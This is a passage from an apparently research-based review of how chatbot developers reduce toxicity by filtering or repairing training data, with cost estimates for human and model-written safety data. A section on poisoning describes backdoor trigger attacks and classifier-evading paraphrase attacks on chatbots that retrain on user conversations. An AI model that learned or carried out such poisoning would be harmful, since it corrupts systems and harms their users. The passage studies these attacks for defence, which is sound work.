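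Suppose that a share *q* of the examples are toxic, and that the classifier has recall *R* and precision *P*. If the developer removes everything it flags, the toxic share of what remains is

$$q' = \frac{q(1-R)}{1 - qR/P}$$

If 15% of the examples are toxic and a filter detects them with 60% recall and 90% precision, the developer removes 10% of the data, and 6.7% of the remaining examples are still toxic.

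Conversations that people are paid to write can be toxic too. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022) report in *There is no rose without a thorn* that a set of crowdworkers' conversations used to train BlenderBot 2.0 contained hate speech, which they blame on inadequate filtering. The chatbot rarely gave unsafe replies in their tests, but one reply demeaned people of certain nationalities. It hadn't searched the internet for that reply, so they concluded that the remark came from its training data. That seems right, but the source could just as easily be the Reddit comments used in the first stage of training as the crowdworkers' conversations.

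### Filtering Reddit by message and by author

In 2020 Xu and colleagues compared removal with replacement by training 400-million-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the Reddit data. Their utterance filter dropped an example if the classifier flagged its context or its target reply, and kept 70% of the data. Their author filter dropped everything written by anyone with more than 12% of their posts flagged, and kept 30%. The replacement model, which is the over-cautious one described earlier, was trained with non sequiturs in half of the flagged examples.

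The table shows how often a classifier flagged the models' replies to Reddit contexts, and how much their replies in polite chat overlapped with human ones, measured by F1. Fine-tuning used crowdworkers' ordinary conversations, with extra non sequiturs only in the last row.

| Treatment of the Reddit data | Flagged, before fine-tuning | F1 overlap, before | Flagged, after fine-tuning | F1 overlap, after |
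|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 0.153 | not reported | not reported |
| Author filter | 11.1% | 0.157 | 6.4% | 0.184 |
| Utterance filter | 5.8% | 0.154 | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Replacement | 0.05% | 0.072 | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Replacement, then non sequiturs in fine-tuning too | 0.05% | 0.072 | 0.2% | 0.186 |

The author filter discarded more than twice as much data as the utterance filter, yet the resulting model was almost twice as toxic as the one trained with the utterance filter. Xu and colleagues conclude that many Reddit users are toxic occasionally, but too seldom to cross the author filter's 12% threshold. DialoGPT's developers used an even cruder method, removing whole forums. The classifier flagged about a fifth of DialoGPT's replies to Reddit contexts, or a tenth when Xu and colleagues made it write longer replies.

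Fine-tuning on polite conversation eliminated the utterance filter's advantage, and may have eliminated most of the benefit of filtering. There is no figure for an unfiltered model of this size after fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning roughly halved the rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter model. A similar drop here would have taken the unfiltered model from 15.9% to about 8%, only one or two percentage points higher than the filtered models.

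Replacing toxic data produced a model that was both safe and able to make small talk only when the fine-tuning data also contained non sequiturs. With a third as many non sequiturs, the classifier flagged 6.1% of replies instead of 0.2%. The 0.2% figure is somewhat suspect because it doesn't measure how often the model changed the subject on Reddit, which the larger model trained from scratch did almost every time.

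The argument for replacing toxic data instead of removing it is that a model trained on filtered data never learns how to respond to hostility. Xu and colleagues cite work by Gehman and co-workers suggesting that a model trained on sanitised text produces less toxicity unprompted but still produces it when given certain prompts.

### Optimus and the repair of fine-tuning data

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice on a newer model. Its four-step method, first circulated as TuneShield, is for developers who want to fine-tune a chatbot on conversations from an untrusted source.

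1. Show each conversation to a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model and ask whether it is safe to write the next turn. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least one half, mark the training pair as toxic.
2. Keep the context of each marked pair and replace the reply with a "healing" reply. This is either a canned reply or a contextual one, which Llama 2 writes for that conversation with instructions to be empathetic and prosocial.
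3. Fine-tune the chatbot on the repaired data.
4. Apply DPO, the preference training described earlier, with the healing reply as the better one and the original toxic reply as the worse one.

The canned reply is word for word the apology that Xu and colleagues wrote for BlenderBot. The classifier in the first step needs no labelled examples because it relies on what Llama 2 has learned about refusing.

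In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 40,000 pairs, with 28,000 from polite conversations between crowdworkers and 12,000 with offensive replies from Reddit, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and DiaSafety. A second dataset had 22,000 pairs, a tenth of them toxic in ways that are harder to recognise out of context. Their replies agree with a toxic remark, express a biased opinion, or ignore signs that the user is in distress. The table shows how often the chatbot gave a toxic reply to a toxic context, according to a separate classifier.

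| Treatment of the data | Offensive data | Harder data |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic pairs added | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Toxic pairs added, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged pairs removed | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Canned healing | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Contextual healing | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Canned healing, then DPO | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Contextual healing, then DPO | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Removal worked surprisingly poorly, given that the classifier caught about 86% of the offensive pairs and wrongly flagged about 2% of the polite ones. After filtering, 6% of the remaining pairs were toxic (roughly 1,700 of 29,000), yet the chatbot gave toxic replies to more than a quarter of toxic contexts.

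The make-up of the data probably explains this. All the harmless pairs came from polite chat, so after filtering, almost all the remaining replies to provoking messages were bad examples. Healing leaves the same 1,700 bad examples in place but puts about 10,300 good ones alongside them. On Reddit, where some people answer hostility decently, a filter that judged only the reply would also leave some good examples, so the gap between removal and replacement would be smaller. The 2020 utterance filter would not leave those examples, because it also dropped any pair with a flagged context.

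DPO also depended on the healing replies in the fine-tuning data. When Cheruvu and colleagues went straight from filtering to DPO without those replies, toxicity on the harder data was 30.9%, compared with 3.2% for the full method. Smaller models didn't need DPO. With the Llama 2 classifier, healing alone reduced toxicity to 0.1% or less on both datasets for a 140-million-parameter chatbot and a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot.

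Canned healing was usually a little safer than contextual healing, but with a good classifier and DPO the difference was at most one percentage point. Contextual healing gave more coherent conversation. On an automatic measure of how well a reply follows from its context, contextual healing without DPO scored about as well as canned healing or better in 17 of 18 comparisons. Given these results, a developer who has the resources to produce contextual replies has little reason to use canned ones.

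The full method made the chatbot somewhat worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Its perplexity on the offensive dataset's polite test conversations was about 6, compared with 5.3 for the undefended model and 4.3 for the model trained without toxic pairs. In one series of tests on the harder data, increasing DPO from one pass to three cut toxicity from 15.7% to 7.5% but raised perplexity from 5.71 to 6.05. None of the tests used harmless messages that look alarming, so it is unknown how much the method adds to over-refusal.

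### Working with a weak classifier

Most developers won't have a classifier that suits their data so well. At the time of the tests, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service detected only 52% and 55% of the offensive pairs, and 56% and 64% of those in the harder data. The next table shows the chatbot's toxicity on the harder data when each classifier was used to select the pairs to remove or heal with contextual replies.

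| Classifier | Flagged pairs removed | Contextual healing | Contextual healing, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Perspective API | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |

DPO matters most in the last two rows, where healing alone left the chatbot more toxic than one trained without the toxic pairs. Its benefit also seems to extend to examples the classifier missed. Perspective API detected only a fifth of the replies that ignored a user's distress, but DPO still reduced such replies from 31.8% to 19.0%. The full method got below the no-toxic-data level in 11 of 12 combinations. The exception was OpenAI's classifier with contextual healing on the offensive data, where the rate was 15.4% against a target of 8.8%.

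Cheruvu and colleagues then deliberately weakened a classifier so that it found only 15% of one type of toxicity and detected the other two as usual. With the full method, overall toxicity was 13.6% when the classifier missed most biased opinions, 9.8% when it missed most replies that ignored distress, and 46.0% when it missed most replies that agreed with toxic remarks. Toxicity was still 28.3% when the classifier found 45% of the agreeing replies. The researchers' claim that their method can tolerate an 85% loss of recall on one type of toxicity therefore holds for only two of the three types. The exception, agreement, was the most common type in the data and is one of the main failures that chatbots learn from Reddit.

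All these rates come from an automatic scorer that favours precision over recall. In tests, it detected only about 60% of toxic replies, so true rates may be around one and a half times as high. If it misses the same share of replies from every chatbot, the ranking is still correct. But repaired data might remove the blatant toxicity that the scorer detects and leave more of the subtle kind, which would exaggerate the improvement. The researchers retrained the scorer on examples of contextual healing so that it wouldn't misclassify replies about hate as hateful, but they didn't use human judges.

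The comparison with StarDSS, a rival method, is less useful. StarDSS scores each part of a reply during fine-tuning and gives the unsafe parts less weight. It left toxicity at 54.3%, but one of its three runs failed and perplexity in the other two was about 229, so the training itself had gone wrong.

### Poisoning through user conversations

People can also add toxic examples to the data deliberately. Some chatbots keep learning after release by retraining on recent conversations with users, as Microsoft designed Tay to do. This is inexpensive and keeps the chatbot up to date, but it lets any user contribute training examples. Developers usually make an attack easier by training only on what users said, leaving out the chatbot's own replies to avoid reinforcing its mistakes.

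Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, measured how much damage this could do. They simulated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, with other chatbots playing the ordinary users. In some conversations, an automated agent joined in and made toxic remarks. They then retrained two chatbots on these conversations. One was BART, a 140-million-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on everyday dialogue, and the other was a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. The table shows the share of toxic replies after retraining, for the kind of agent that was most effective overall.

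| Conversations poisoned | BART, polite contexts | BART, toxic contexts | BlenderBot, polite contexts | BlenderBot, toxic contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

Poisoning 1% of conversations made the BART chatbot give toxic replies to almost one in ten toxic contexts, while polite users would hardly have noticed a change. An attacker had to poison a large share of the conversations to affect polite users much. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better because its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations chosen for empathy and other good qualities. This explanation fits the evidence for written safe replies, but the two models also differ in size and design.

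An attacker can also use a backdoor attack, in which the agent says something harmless containing a chosen trigger word, then makes a toxic remark at its next turn. The retrained chatbot learns to associate the trigger with toxicity. With 30% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 89.6% of messages containing the trigger but only 3.3% of other polite messages, so a developer who tested it on ordinary conversation could easily miss the problem.

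Filtering the new conversations before training worked well until the attackers adapted. It cut BART's toxic replies to toxic contexts from 60.5% to 5.9%, although the same classifier did the filtering and the scoring. The researchers then used a program to replace words in the toxic remarks with near-synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged them as toxic. The filtered chatbot's rate was then 36.7%, and adding a second filter on its replies lowered it to 18.2%.

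Repairing the data protected against adaptive attacks better than filtering it did. Cheruvu and colleagues reran the adaptive attacks from 2023 to compare the double filter with Optimus, which repairs data through contextual healing.

| Defence | Random toxicity attack, toxic contexts | Backdoor attack, messages with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 62.2% |
| Filters before training and on replies | 18.1% | 15.6% |
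| Optimus | 0.6% | 0.04% |

Optimus also used a better classifier than the double filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacement. In a tougher test, attackers who knew the system tricked the model that writes the healing replies into producing toxic ones for about a tenth of the attacked contexts. The final chatbot's toxicity was then 17.3%, compared with 13.1% without an attack.

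Neither study looked at who was sending the messages. The author filter that did badly on Reddit might work better against an attacker, because the attacker's accounts would contain far more toxicity than an average user's. The attacker could try to evade the filter by opening many accounts and behaving well most of the time.

### Classifier bias against minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave language models text in different dialects and with different group names, and had programs and people rate the output. After detoxification, the models did worse with African American English and with text that mentioned minority groups. The researchers traced this to the kind of dataset bias mentioned earlier, which links toxicity with group names as well as dialect.

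*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) distinguishes the ability to handle text about a group from the ability to handle text by its members, either of which a model can lose this way. A chatbot could learn to discuss racism well in standard English and still respond badly to people who write in African American English.

The harm from a biased classifier depends on what the developer does with the messages it flags. Suppose that 2% of the harmless messages in a dataset are in a minority dialect, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those and 5% of the rest. If the developer removes flagged messages one at a time, the dialect's share falls from 2% to about 1.7%. This loss matters, but the model still trains on plenty of ordinary replies to people who write in that dialect.

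An author filter with a 12% limit would be much worse, because it would amplify even a modest bias in the classifier. If harmless authors had a hundred posts each and the classifier's errors were spread at random, the filter would remove about 97% of those who write in the minority dialect and almost none of the others.

Canned healing would instead give a fifth of the harmless messages in that dialect an apology as their target reply, so the chatbot would learn to answer those speakers evasively. Removal would give it less practice with the dialect but wouldn't teach it to be evasive. Contextual healing should do the least harm, because even a wrongly flagged message would get a sensible reply. None of these studies compared the three methods, but a developer could do so fairly easily by counting flags and deflections separately for each dialect.

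### Keeping toxic text in pre-training

Developers still commonly filter the text used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or similar material at that stage. The developers then trained a separate model on safety and merged what it had learned into the final model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers should leave some toxic text in the training data. They start from evidence that preference training bypasses a model's toxic features without removing them. They reason that if later training has to work around toxicity anyway, the model should represent it clearly.

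Their argument concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. For concept *i*, they define entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v_i* and *v_j* are the directions for concepts *i* and *j*, each of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless one. At 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a toy model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them brought the figure down.

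Li and colleagues then trained a series of one-billion-parameter language models on the same filtered web text, adding posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal state recognised toxicity about one percentage point better, on average, in the 25% model than in the model with no 4chan text. This average gain matters less than the increase in the number of model parts where the classifiers recognised toxicity very well, because a developer would use those parts to control toxicity.

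The researchers controlled toxicity by steering, which shifts the activity of 30 such parts away from toxicity while the model writes. More 4chan text made the models more toxic without steering, but with steering, toxicity fell as the researchers added some 4chan text and rose again when they added more. They don't recommend going as high as 25%. Models trained on a moderate amount also scored higher on a test of general knowledge, though they had seen more text in total, which could explain some of the gain.

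This looks like a good reason to doubt that maximum filtering is best, though they call it a definitive answer to the question of whether to filter. They tested only one small model size and one source of toxic text, and their main results depend on steering, which most chatbot developers don't use. No one has tested whether a chatbot fine-tuned on safe replies would benefit from earlier training on 4chan text.

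*Safety Pretraining* argues the opposite, that developers should deal with harmful text before the model learns from it, because they can't reliably remove it afterwards. The researchers scored web text from 0 to 5 for harm with two classifiers and kept the higher score, accepting more false alarms to miss less harmful text. Because harmful text can contain facts worth knowing, they had a language model rewrite it with an explanation of what was wrong, rather than simply discarding it. This produced about 100 billion tokens. One web page offered a postcard of a lynching with hardly any comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how racism led to it.

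They also put a marker next to harmful passages that remained in the data. When the finished model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the marker likely. Together with the refusal examples described earlier, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, so the success rate isn't a measure of toxicity.

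The two approaches differ less than their titles suggest. Both are based on the idea that a model has to learn what toxic language is, and *Safety Pretraining* marks harmful text to help the model separate it from the rest. They differ on whether to train on the raw text without a label. Li and colleagues' approach is reasonable to try for a company that runs its own chatbot and controls every later stage. It is riskier for an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can switch the steering off, leaving it more toxic than if its developers had filtered the data.

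Filtering may also last longer than safety training when somebody deliberately fine-tunes a model to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers had filtered information about biological threats out of the pre-training data. The models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. Toxicity is probably easier to put back, because insults are short and need no expertise, while a model that has never read about dangerous pathogens has a lot to learn. The BART chatbot picked up insults from 1% of its conversations.

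## How much time and labour does the data take, and can models supply it?

Critics say that safe examples don't scale, because a developer who has collected them for insults in English has to start again for another language, subject or kind of attack, or when the policy changes. People have to write and label the replies in each new batch, then check the labels.

Xu and colleagues accept much of this. Their workers were English speakers in the United States, and the researchers expect developers to keep updating the data as language and ideas of what is offensive change. Kim and colleagues warn that ProsocialDialog's rules of thumb come mainly from US culture and may not suit other countries or later times.

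The size of the problem depends on how much a chatbot can carry over from one batch to another. Suppose a developer cares about 12 subjects, 10 languages and 5 kinds of attack, and that a chatbot needs 1,000 conversations to learn each thing. If nothing carries over, every combination needs its own conversations:

$$12 \times 10 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 600{,}000$$

If the chatbot can learn about subjects, languages and attacks separately and then combine them, it needs far fewer:

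$$(12 + 10 + 5) \times 1{,}000 = 27{,}000$$

Real chatbots are somewhere in between, since their protection partly extends to new attacks.

### What people did for three datasets

| | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | ProsocialDialog | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished conversations | 5,784 | 58,137 | 7,881 |
| What people wrote | About 40,000 messages to chatbots | About 108,000 replies, and a reason for each of 497,000 safety labels | Objections to unsafe remarks, and 11,246 replies to objections |
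| What people checked | Every utterance, at least three people each | Every conversation, three people in each of two rounds | Every objection and every reply, three people each |
| Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.53 | 0.49 on safety labels | 0.21 on objections, 0.45 on replies |

The figure of 108,000 replies assumes that every ProsocialDialog conversation has four or six turns, of which people wrote one or two.

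Kim and colleagues give the fullest account of the labour. They paid 212 workers about $15 an hour on average. On average, each worker produced about 500 replies and 2,300 safety labels, with a written reason for every label. Assuming each label and its reason took 30 seconds, the labels alone would have taken about 4,100 hours and cost $62,000. Training the larger of their two models took 70 hours on at most four graphics processors, so the labour must have cost far more than the computing.

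Checking also created more work. About 8,100 ProsocialDialog conversations had to be redone after the first round of checks, and another 2,000 after the second. For SaFeRDialogues, Ung and colleagues discarded 30% of the replies to objections. For each reply they kept, people had to write an average of 1.4 replies and do more than four checks, because the discarded replies had to be checked too. Ung and colleagues say only that the pay was "well above minimum wage".

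GPT-3 drafted more than half of the utterances in ProsocialDialog, but its drafts were often inconsistent. Workers made an average of 2.8 corrections per conversation, including changes to one another's replies, and the average conversation has only 5.7 utterances. Workers could also choose from suggested rules of thumb, some machine-written, but they wrote their own about 60% of the time.

### The cost of one round of attacks

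A rough estimate for a collection the size of Bot-Adversarial Dialogue needs only a few numbers. If people hold *D* conversations lasting *t*_c hours each, and *k* people spend *t*_v hours checking each of *U* utterances, the cost at an hourly wage *w* is

$$C = w\,(D\,t_c + k\,U\,t_v)$$

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, *D* | 5,784 | Reported |
| Utterances checked, *U* | 78,874, from both people and chatbots | Reported |
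| Checkers per utterance, *k* | 3 | Reported as a minimum |
| Time per conversation, *t*_c | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| Time per check, *t*_v | 10 seconds | Assumption |
| Hourly pay, *w* | $15 | Assumption, taken from ProsocialDialog |

The conversations take 964 hours and the checks take 657, for a total of about 1,620 hours at a cost of about $24,300. Halving both assumed times lowers the cost to about $12,200, and doubling them raises it to about $48,600. These figures exclude the researchers' time, platform fees, trial runs and rejected work.

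The estimate also assumes that the same workers sorted each utterance by type of offence and verified the original safety labels. If Xu and colleagues had the chatbots' 38,904 replies checked separately, that would add about 324 hours and $4,900.

Even the highest figure is less than many researchers earn in a year, so one round isn't too expensive for a company. Critics have a better argument in the cost of repeating it. At $24,300, each chatbot reply costs about 63 cents to collect and check, whether or not it is unsafe, so finding an unsafe reply costs more when they are rarer. Workers drew unsafe replies from BlenderBot 29.4% of the time, which works out to about $2.10 per unsafe reply. They drew them 9.9% of the time from the version with the newer run-time classifier, which raises the cost to $6.30.

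As a chatbot gets safer, each new example of an unsafe reply costs more to collect. The safest system that Xu and colleagues tested combined the classifier trained on attacks with one for sensitive topics, and 3.4% of its replies to held-out attacks were unsafe. At that rate, collecting one unsafe reply would cost about $18.

By the same estimate, each conversation costs about $4.20. Covering every combination in the earlier example would cost $2.5 million, compared with $113,000 if the chatbot could combine what it had learned. A large AI company could afford either amount, but few university groups could afford $2.5 million.

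Developers who publish their data save others the work of collecting it. Ung and colleagues took their unsafe remarks from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and Cheruvu and colleagues used it six years later as a source of toxic examples for Optimus. But Americans wrote the attacks in that dataset in English against the chatbots of 2020, so reusing them is little help to a developer who needs another language or a new kind of attack.

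### When the checkers disagree

One reason for using three checkers is that people often disagree about toxicity. The agreement scores in the table are Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the observed rate of disagreement and *D_e* is the rate expected by chance. If people apply a yes-or-no label a share *p* of the time, *D_e* is about 2*p*(1 − *p*).

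About 40% of the utterances in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue are offensive, so *D_e* is about 0.48. An alpha of 0.53 then means that two checkers disagreed about 23% of the time. The alpha of 0.21 for SaFeRDialogues' objections is less bad than it looks, because about 70% of the labels fell into one category. That reduces *D_e* to 0.42, so two checkers disagreed about a third of the time. Ung and colleagues say that workers interpreted the task differently. Some expected an objection to name the offence, while others accepted a reply that expressed a different opinion.

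Suppose that every utterance has a correct label and that each checker independently gets it right with probability *a*. A 23% rate of disagreement implies that *a* is about 0.87. The chance that a majority of three is right is then

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.95$$

Three checkers would reduce the error rate from 13% to about 5%. Five would reduce it to about 2%, but would add about 440 hours and $6,600 to the estimate above.

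The calculation depends on there being a correct label, which is often doubtful for toxicity. If a remark offends members of one minority and hardly anyone else, adding more checkers from the majority only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss this kind of offence because they rely on consensus.

Kim and colleagues kept more of the disagreement. If nobody thought a remark required human intervention, one vote for caution made it "possibly needs caution", two made it "probably needs caution" and three made it "needs caution". They also published the individual labels, so other developers can apply a different rule without paying for new ones. Keeping the minority vote seems better than discarding it, though the labels still leave out the opinions of people who weren't among the workers.

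### The effect on the people doing the work

Reading and writing toxic text can harm people, and hourly pay doesn't measure that harm. Workers wrote about 20,000 of the offensive messages in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Three people also checked each of the dataset's roughly 31,000 offensive utterances, which meant reading offensive text more than 90,000 times. The workers who wrote objections and apologies for SaFeRDialogues then read excerpts from the same conversations.

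Kim and colleagues had GPT-3 write the objectionable side of their conversations partly to protect workers from psychological harm. On this danger they cite Roberts (2017) and Steiger and co-workers (2021), who studied the psychological well-being of commercial content moderators. The risk was probably lower for ProsocialDialog workers than for moderators, who read such material as a job. At 30 seconds per label, the average worker would have spent about 20 hours on safety labels. That is still a lot of time to spend reading about cruelty and prejudice, and some workers may have spent much longer.

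The researchers also took precautions. They admitted only adults, warned them about the content and let them return any task that upset them. Workers could contact the researchers from the task page and get an answer within 24 hours, and the researchers directed anyone in difficulty to a free crisis line. An ethics board approved the study. These measures are sensible, but they put much of the responsibility on workers to notice their own distress and give up paid work because of it.

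Having a model write the toxic side of the conversation reduced people's exposure to toxic text but did not end it, because they still had to read that text to answer and label it. Cheruvu and colleagues reduced exposure further by using automatic measures almost throughout and reading only a few samples to understand their classifiers' mistakes. Their study therefore has no human judgments of whether the repaired chatbot was really less toxic.

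### How few examples might be enough

Several results described earlier suggest that a few hundred safe examples may be enough, which would remove most of these costs. Kim and Kim used 256 stock refusals to make an 8-billion-parameter model turn down nearly all openly harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues estimated that making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. At a generous five minutes per short reply, one person could write 256 replies in about 21 hours for $320.

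Those results mostly concern modern models that can already interpret harmful requests and need training only on when to refuse. *Optimus* deals more directly with toxic conversation. In its harder dataset, 2,200 of 22,000 training pairs were toxic. The classifier's measured error rates suggest that the method replaced about 2,400 replies in that dataset, which was enough to make the chatbot less toxic than one trained without the toxic pairs.

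So a few thousand replies can reduce toxicity a lot, at least when the test resembles the training data. The chatbot was also a version of Llama 2 that already had safety training, and a model without that training might need more replies.

SaFeRDialogues suggests that some of the human effort in larger datasets is wasted. Its training set contained 6,305 conversations with varied replies from people, yet more than 80% of the fine-tuned BlenderBot's replies to complaints were one of five apologies. A smaller chatbot, DialoGPT, gave its five most common replies 60% of the time after the same training. A few hundred examples might have taught the same apologies, although Ung and colleagues didn't test this. The rarer replies in the training set may also have helped in unusual situations.

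A small dataset has less room for the examples that prevent over-refusal. Kim and Kim found that varying the refusal sentence helped even with only 256 harmful requests, but WildJailbreak needed two kinds of harmless prompt to balance its two kinds of attack. Broad coverage also takes many examples. Training on XGuard-Train's 14,000 conversations protected much better against long attacks than training on an earlier set of about 1,500, though the newer data differed in quality too. A few hundred examples may teach a model to refuse, but they can't cover many subjects, languages and harmless look-alikes at once.

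### What model-written replies cost

Cheruvu and colleagues timed each part of Optimus on two A100 graphics processors, using the harder dataset and replies written to fit the context.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Classify 22,000 training pairs | 0.38 |
| Write 2,200 safe replies | 1.25 |
| Fine-tune the chatbot and apply DPO | 2.49 |
| Fine-tune without the defence, for comparison | 1.22 |

The defence therefore takes 4.12 hours in total, more than three times as long as the 1.22 hours for ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference is less than three hours. If renting one A100 costs $2 an hour, the extra computing costs about $12.

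The next table compares the first two steps with human labour. It assumes that a person takes two minutes to write a reply and that three people take ten seconds each to classify a pair, all paid $15 an hour.

| Job | Cost by model | Estimated cost by people |
|---|---|---|
| Classify 22,000 pairs | $1.50 | $2,750 |
| Write 2,200 replies | $5 | $1,100 |

A model can write replies for a tiny fraction of what it costs to have people write them. This would hold even if the assumptions were several times too high or too low.

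The low price of model-written replies also weakens the old argument for canned sentences. In 2020 no team could write replies for the roughly 450 million flagged pairs in BlenderBot's Reddit data. At two minutes each, they would have cost $225 million. At the speed and rental price above, a model could write them for about $1 million, and classifying all 1.5 billion pairs would cost another $100,000. A canned sentence is still cheaper, but a large developer could now afford model-written replies.

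Changing a policy also takes much less time and labour than it used to. If a developer wants the chatbot to explain its objections to bigotry instead of changing the subject, people would have to rewrite the replies under ProsocialDialog's method. With Optimus, the developer can edit the instruction to the model that writes the replies and run it for another hour and a quarter.

However, the low prices don't include earlier human work. The Llama 2 chat models that classify the pairs and write the replies learned to recognise danger partly from adversarial prompts paired with safe answers, and from a reward model trained for safety. Meta had already paid for that training when Cheruvu and colleagues downloaded the models, so Optimus can work without new safety labels.

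### Blind spots and repetition

In Optimus, Llama 2 models identify the toxic replies, write the replacements and then learn from them. If these models all miss the same kind of toxicity, replies of that kind could pass through the whole process undetected.

A developer could add a classifier from another company, but it may have the same weakness. OpenAI's moderation service caught 84% of the biased opinions in the harder dataset but only 37% of the replies that ignored signs of a user's distress. Perspective API caught 20% of those replies, which was also its worst result. Using both services would catch between 37% and 56% of them, depending on how many replies both caught.

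Repetition is another problem. Cheruvu and colleagues give an example of the contextual reply they want when a user asks what would happen if hate crimes were legal. The reply declines to discuss anything that promotes hate, recommends inclusivity and respect, and asks whether there is anything else to talk about. It would fit almost any bigoted remark, and it doesn't explain why hate crimes are illegal. Generating thousands of such replies would take a developer more time and labour than using a canned sentence, and the replies would not be much better.

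Developers can get more varied conversations by starting from a range of human material. The opening remarks in ProsocialDialog came from three datasets that included Reddit posts, newspaper advice columns and statements from hate sites. The model continued those situations, which is easier than inventing thousands of different ones. But if the starting material leaves out a subject or a group of people, the generated conversations are likely to do so too.

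### Checking what the models produce

Choosing a classifier still requires some human labels. Cheruvu and colleagues asked each model the same question in ten wordings. On the offensive dataset, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 caught 86% of toxic pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points across wordings. The 70-billion-parameter version caught only 73%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A developer who assumed the largest model was best and tried only one wording could have chosen badly without knowing it. The researchers found these differences because they had thousands of pairs that people had already labelled.

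The share of toxic examples in the data also affects how many of a classifier's flags are correct. In a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless pairs, nearly 97% of the flags from the classifier used on the harder dataset were correct. But the training data had nine harmless pairs for every toxic one. If the classifier made mistakes at the same rates there, about 560 of its roughly 2,400 flags were wrong, so nearly a quarter of the new replies replaced good ones. Three people could check all the flagged pairs with about 20 hours of combined work, for $300.

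Checking every generated reply would bring back much of the cost that the model saved, so developers check samples. If a share *p* of the replies are bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad reply, a sample must contain about 3/*p* replies, where *p* is the proportion that are bad. That means about 300 replies if 1% are bad, or 3,000 if 0.1% are. The sample doesn't need to grow with the dataset, which is the main reason generated data can save so much labour. Three people could check 3,000 replies in 25 hours for $375, whether the model had written ten thousand replies or ten million.

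Reading even a small sample of replies would reveal some serious failures. In the attack on the model that writes Optimus's replies, about 10.5% of the replies to attacked contexts were toxic. Someone who read 30 of them at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one toxic reply.

Even with a larger sample, a lenient pass mark can let faulty batches through. SafeConv accepted a batch if at most five of 100 sampled exchanges contained errors. Under that rule, a batch in which 8% of exchanges were wrong would still pass about 18% of the time.

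One sample for the whole dataset can also miss a problem in one language or subject. To rule out a 0.1% failure rate separately for 12 subjects in each of 10 languages, a developer needs people to read 360,000 replies. With three checkers per reply, that takes 3,000 hours and $45,000, nearly twice the estimate for a whole round of attacks. Ruling out only a 1% failure rate cuts the cost to $4,500. The choice depends on how much harm a rare bad reply could do, and a model can't make it until somebody decides what counts as harm.

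Disagreement among checkers limits what even a large audit can establish. If three checkers reach the wrong majority decision 5% of the time, they will flag about 150 replies in a clean sample of 3,000. Someone with more time or expertise then has to decide which objections to accept. That person also has to read any toxic text the model produced, so automation reduces the distress without eliminating it.

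People also have to find out which way of generating data works. For Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude drafted and rewrote the replies, but the researchers had to leave steps out and compare the results to learn how much the final rewrite mattered. Without that rewrite, the same model produced much less effective training data.
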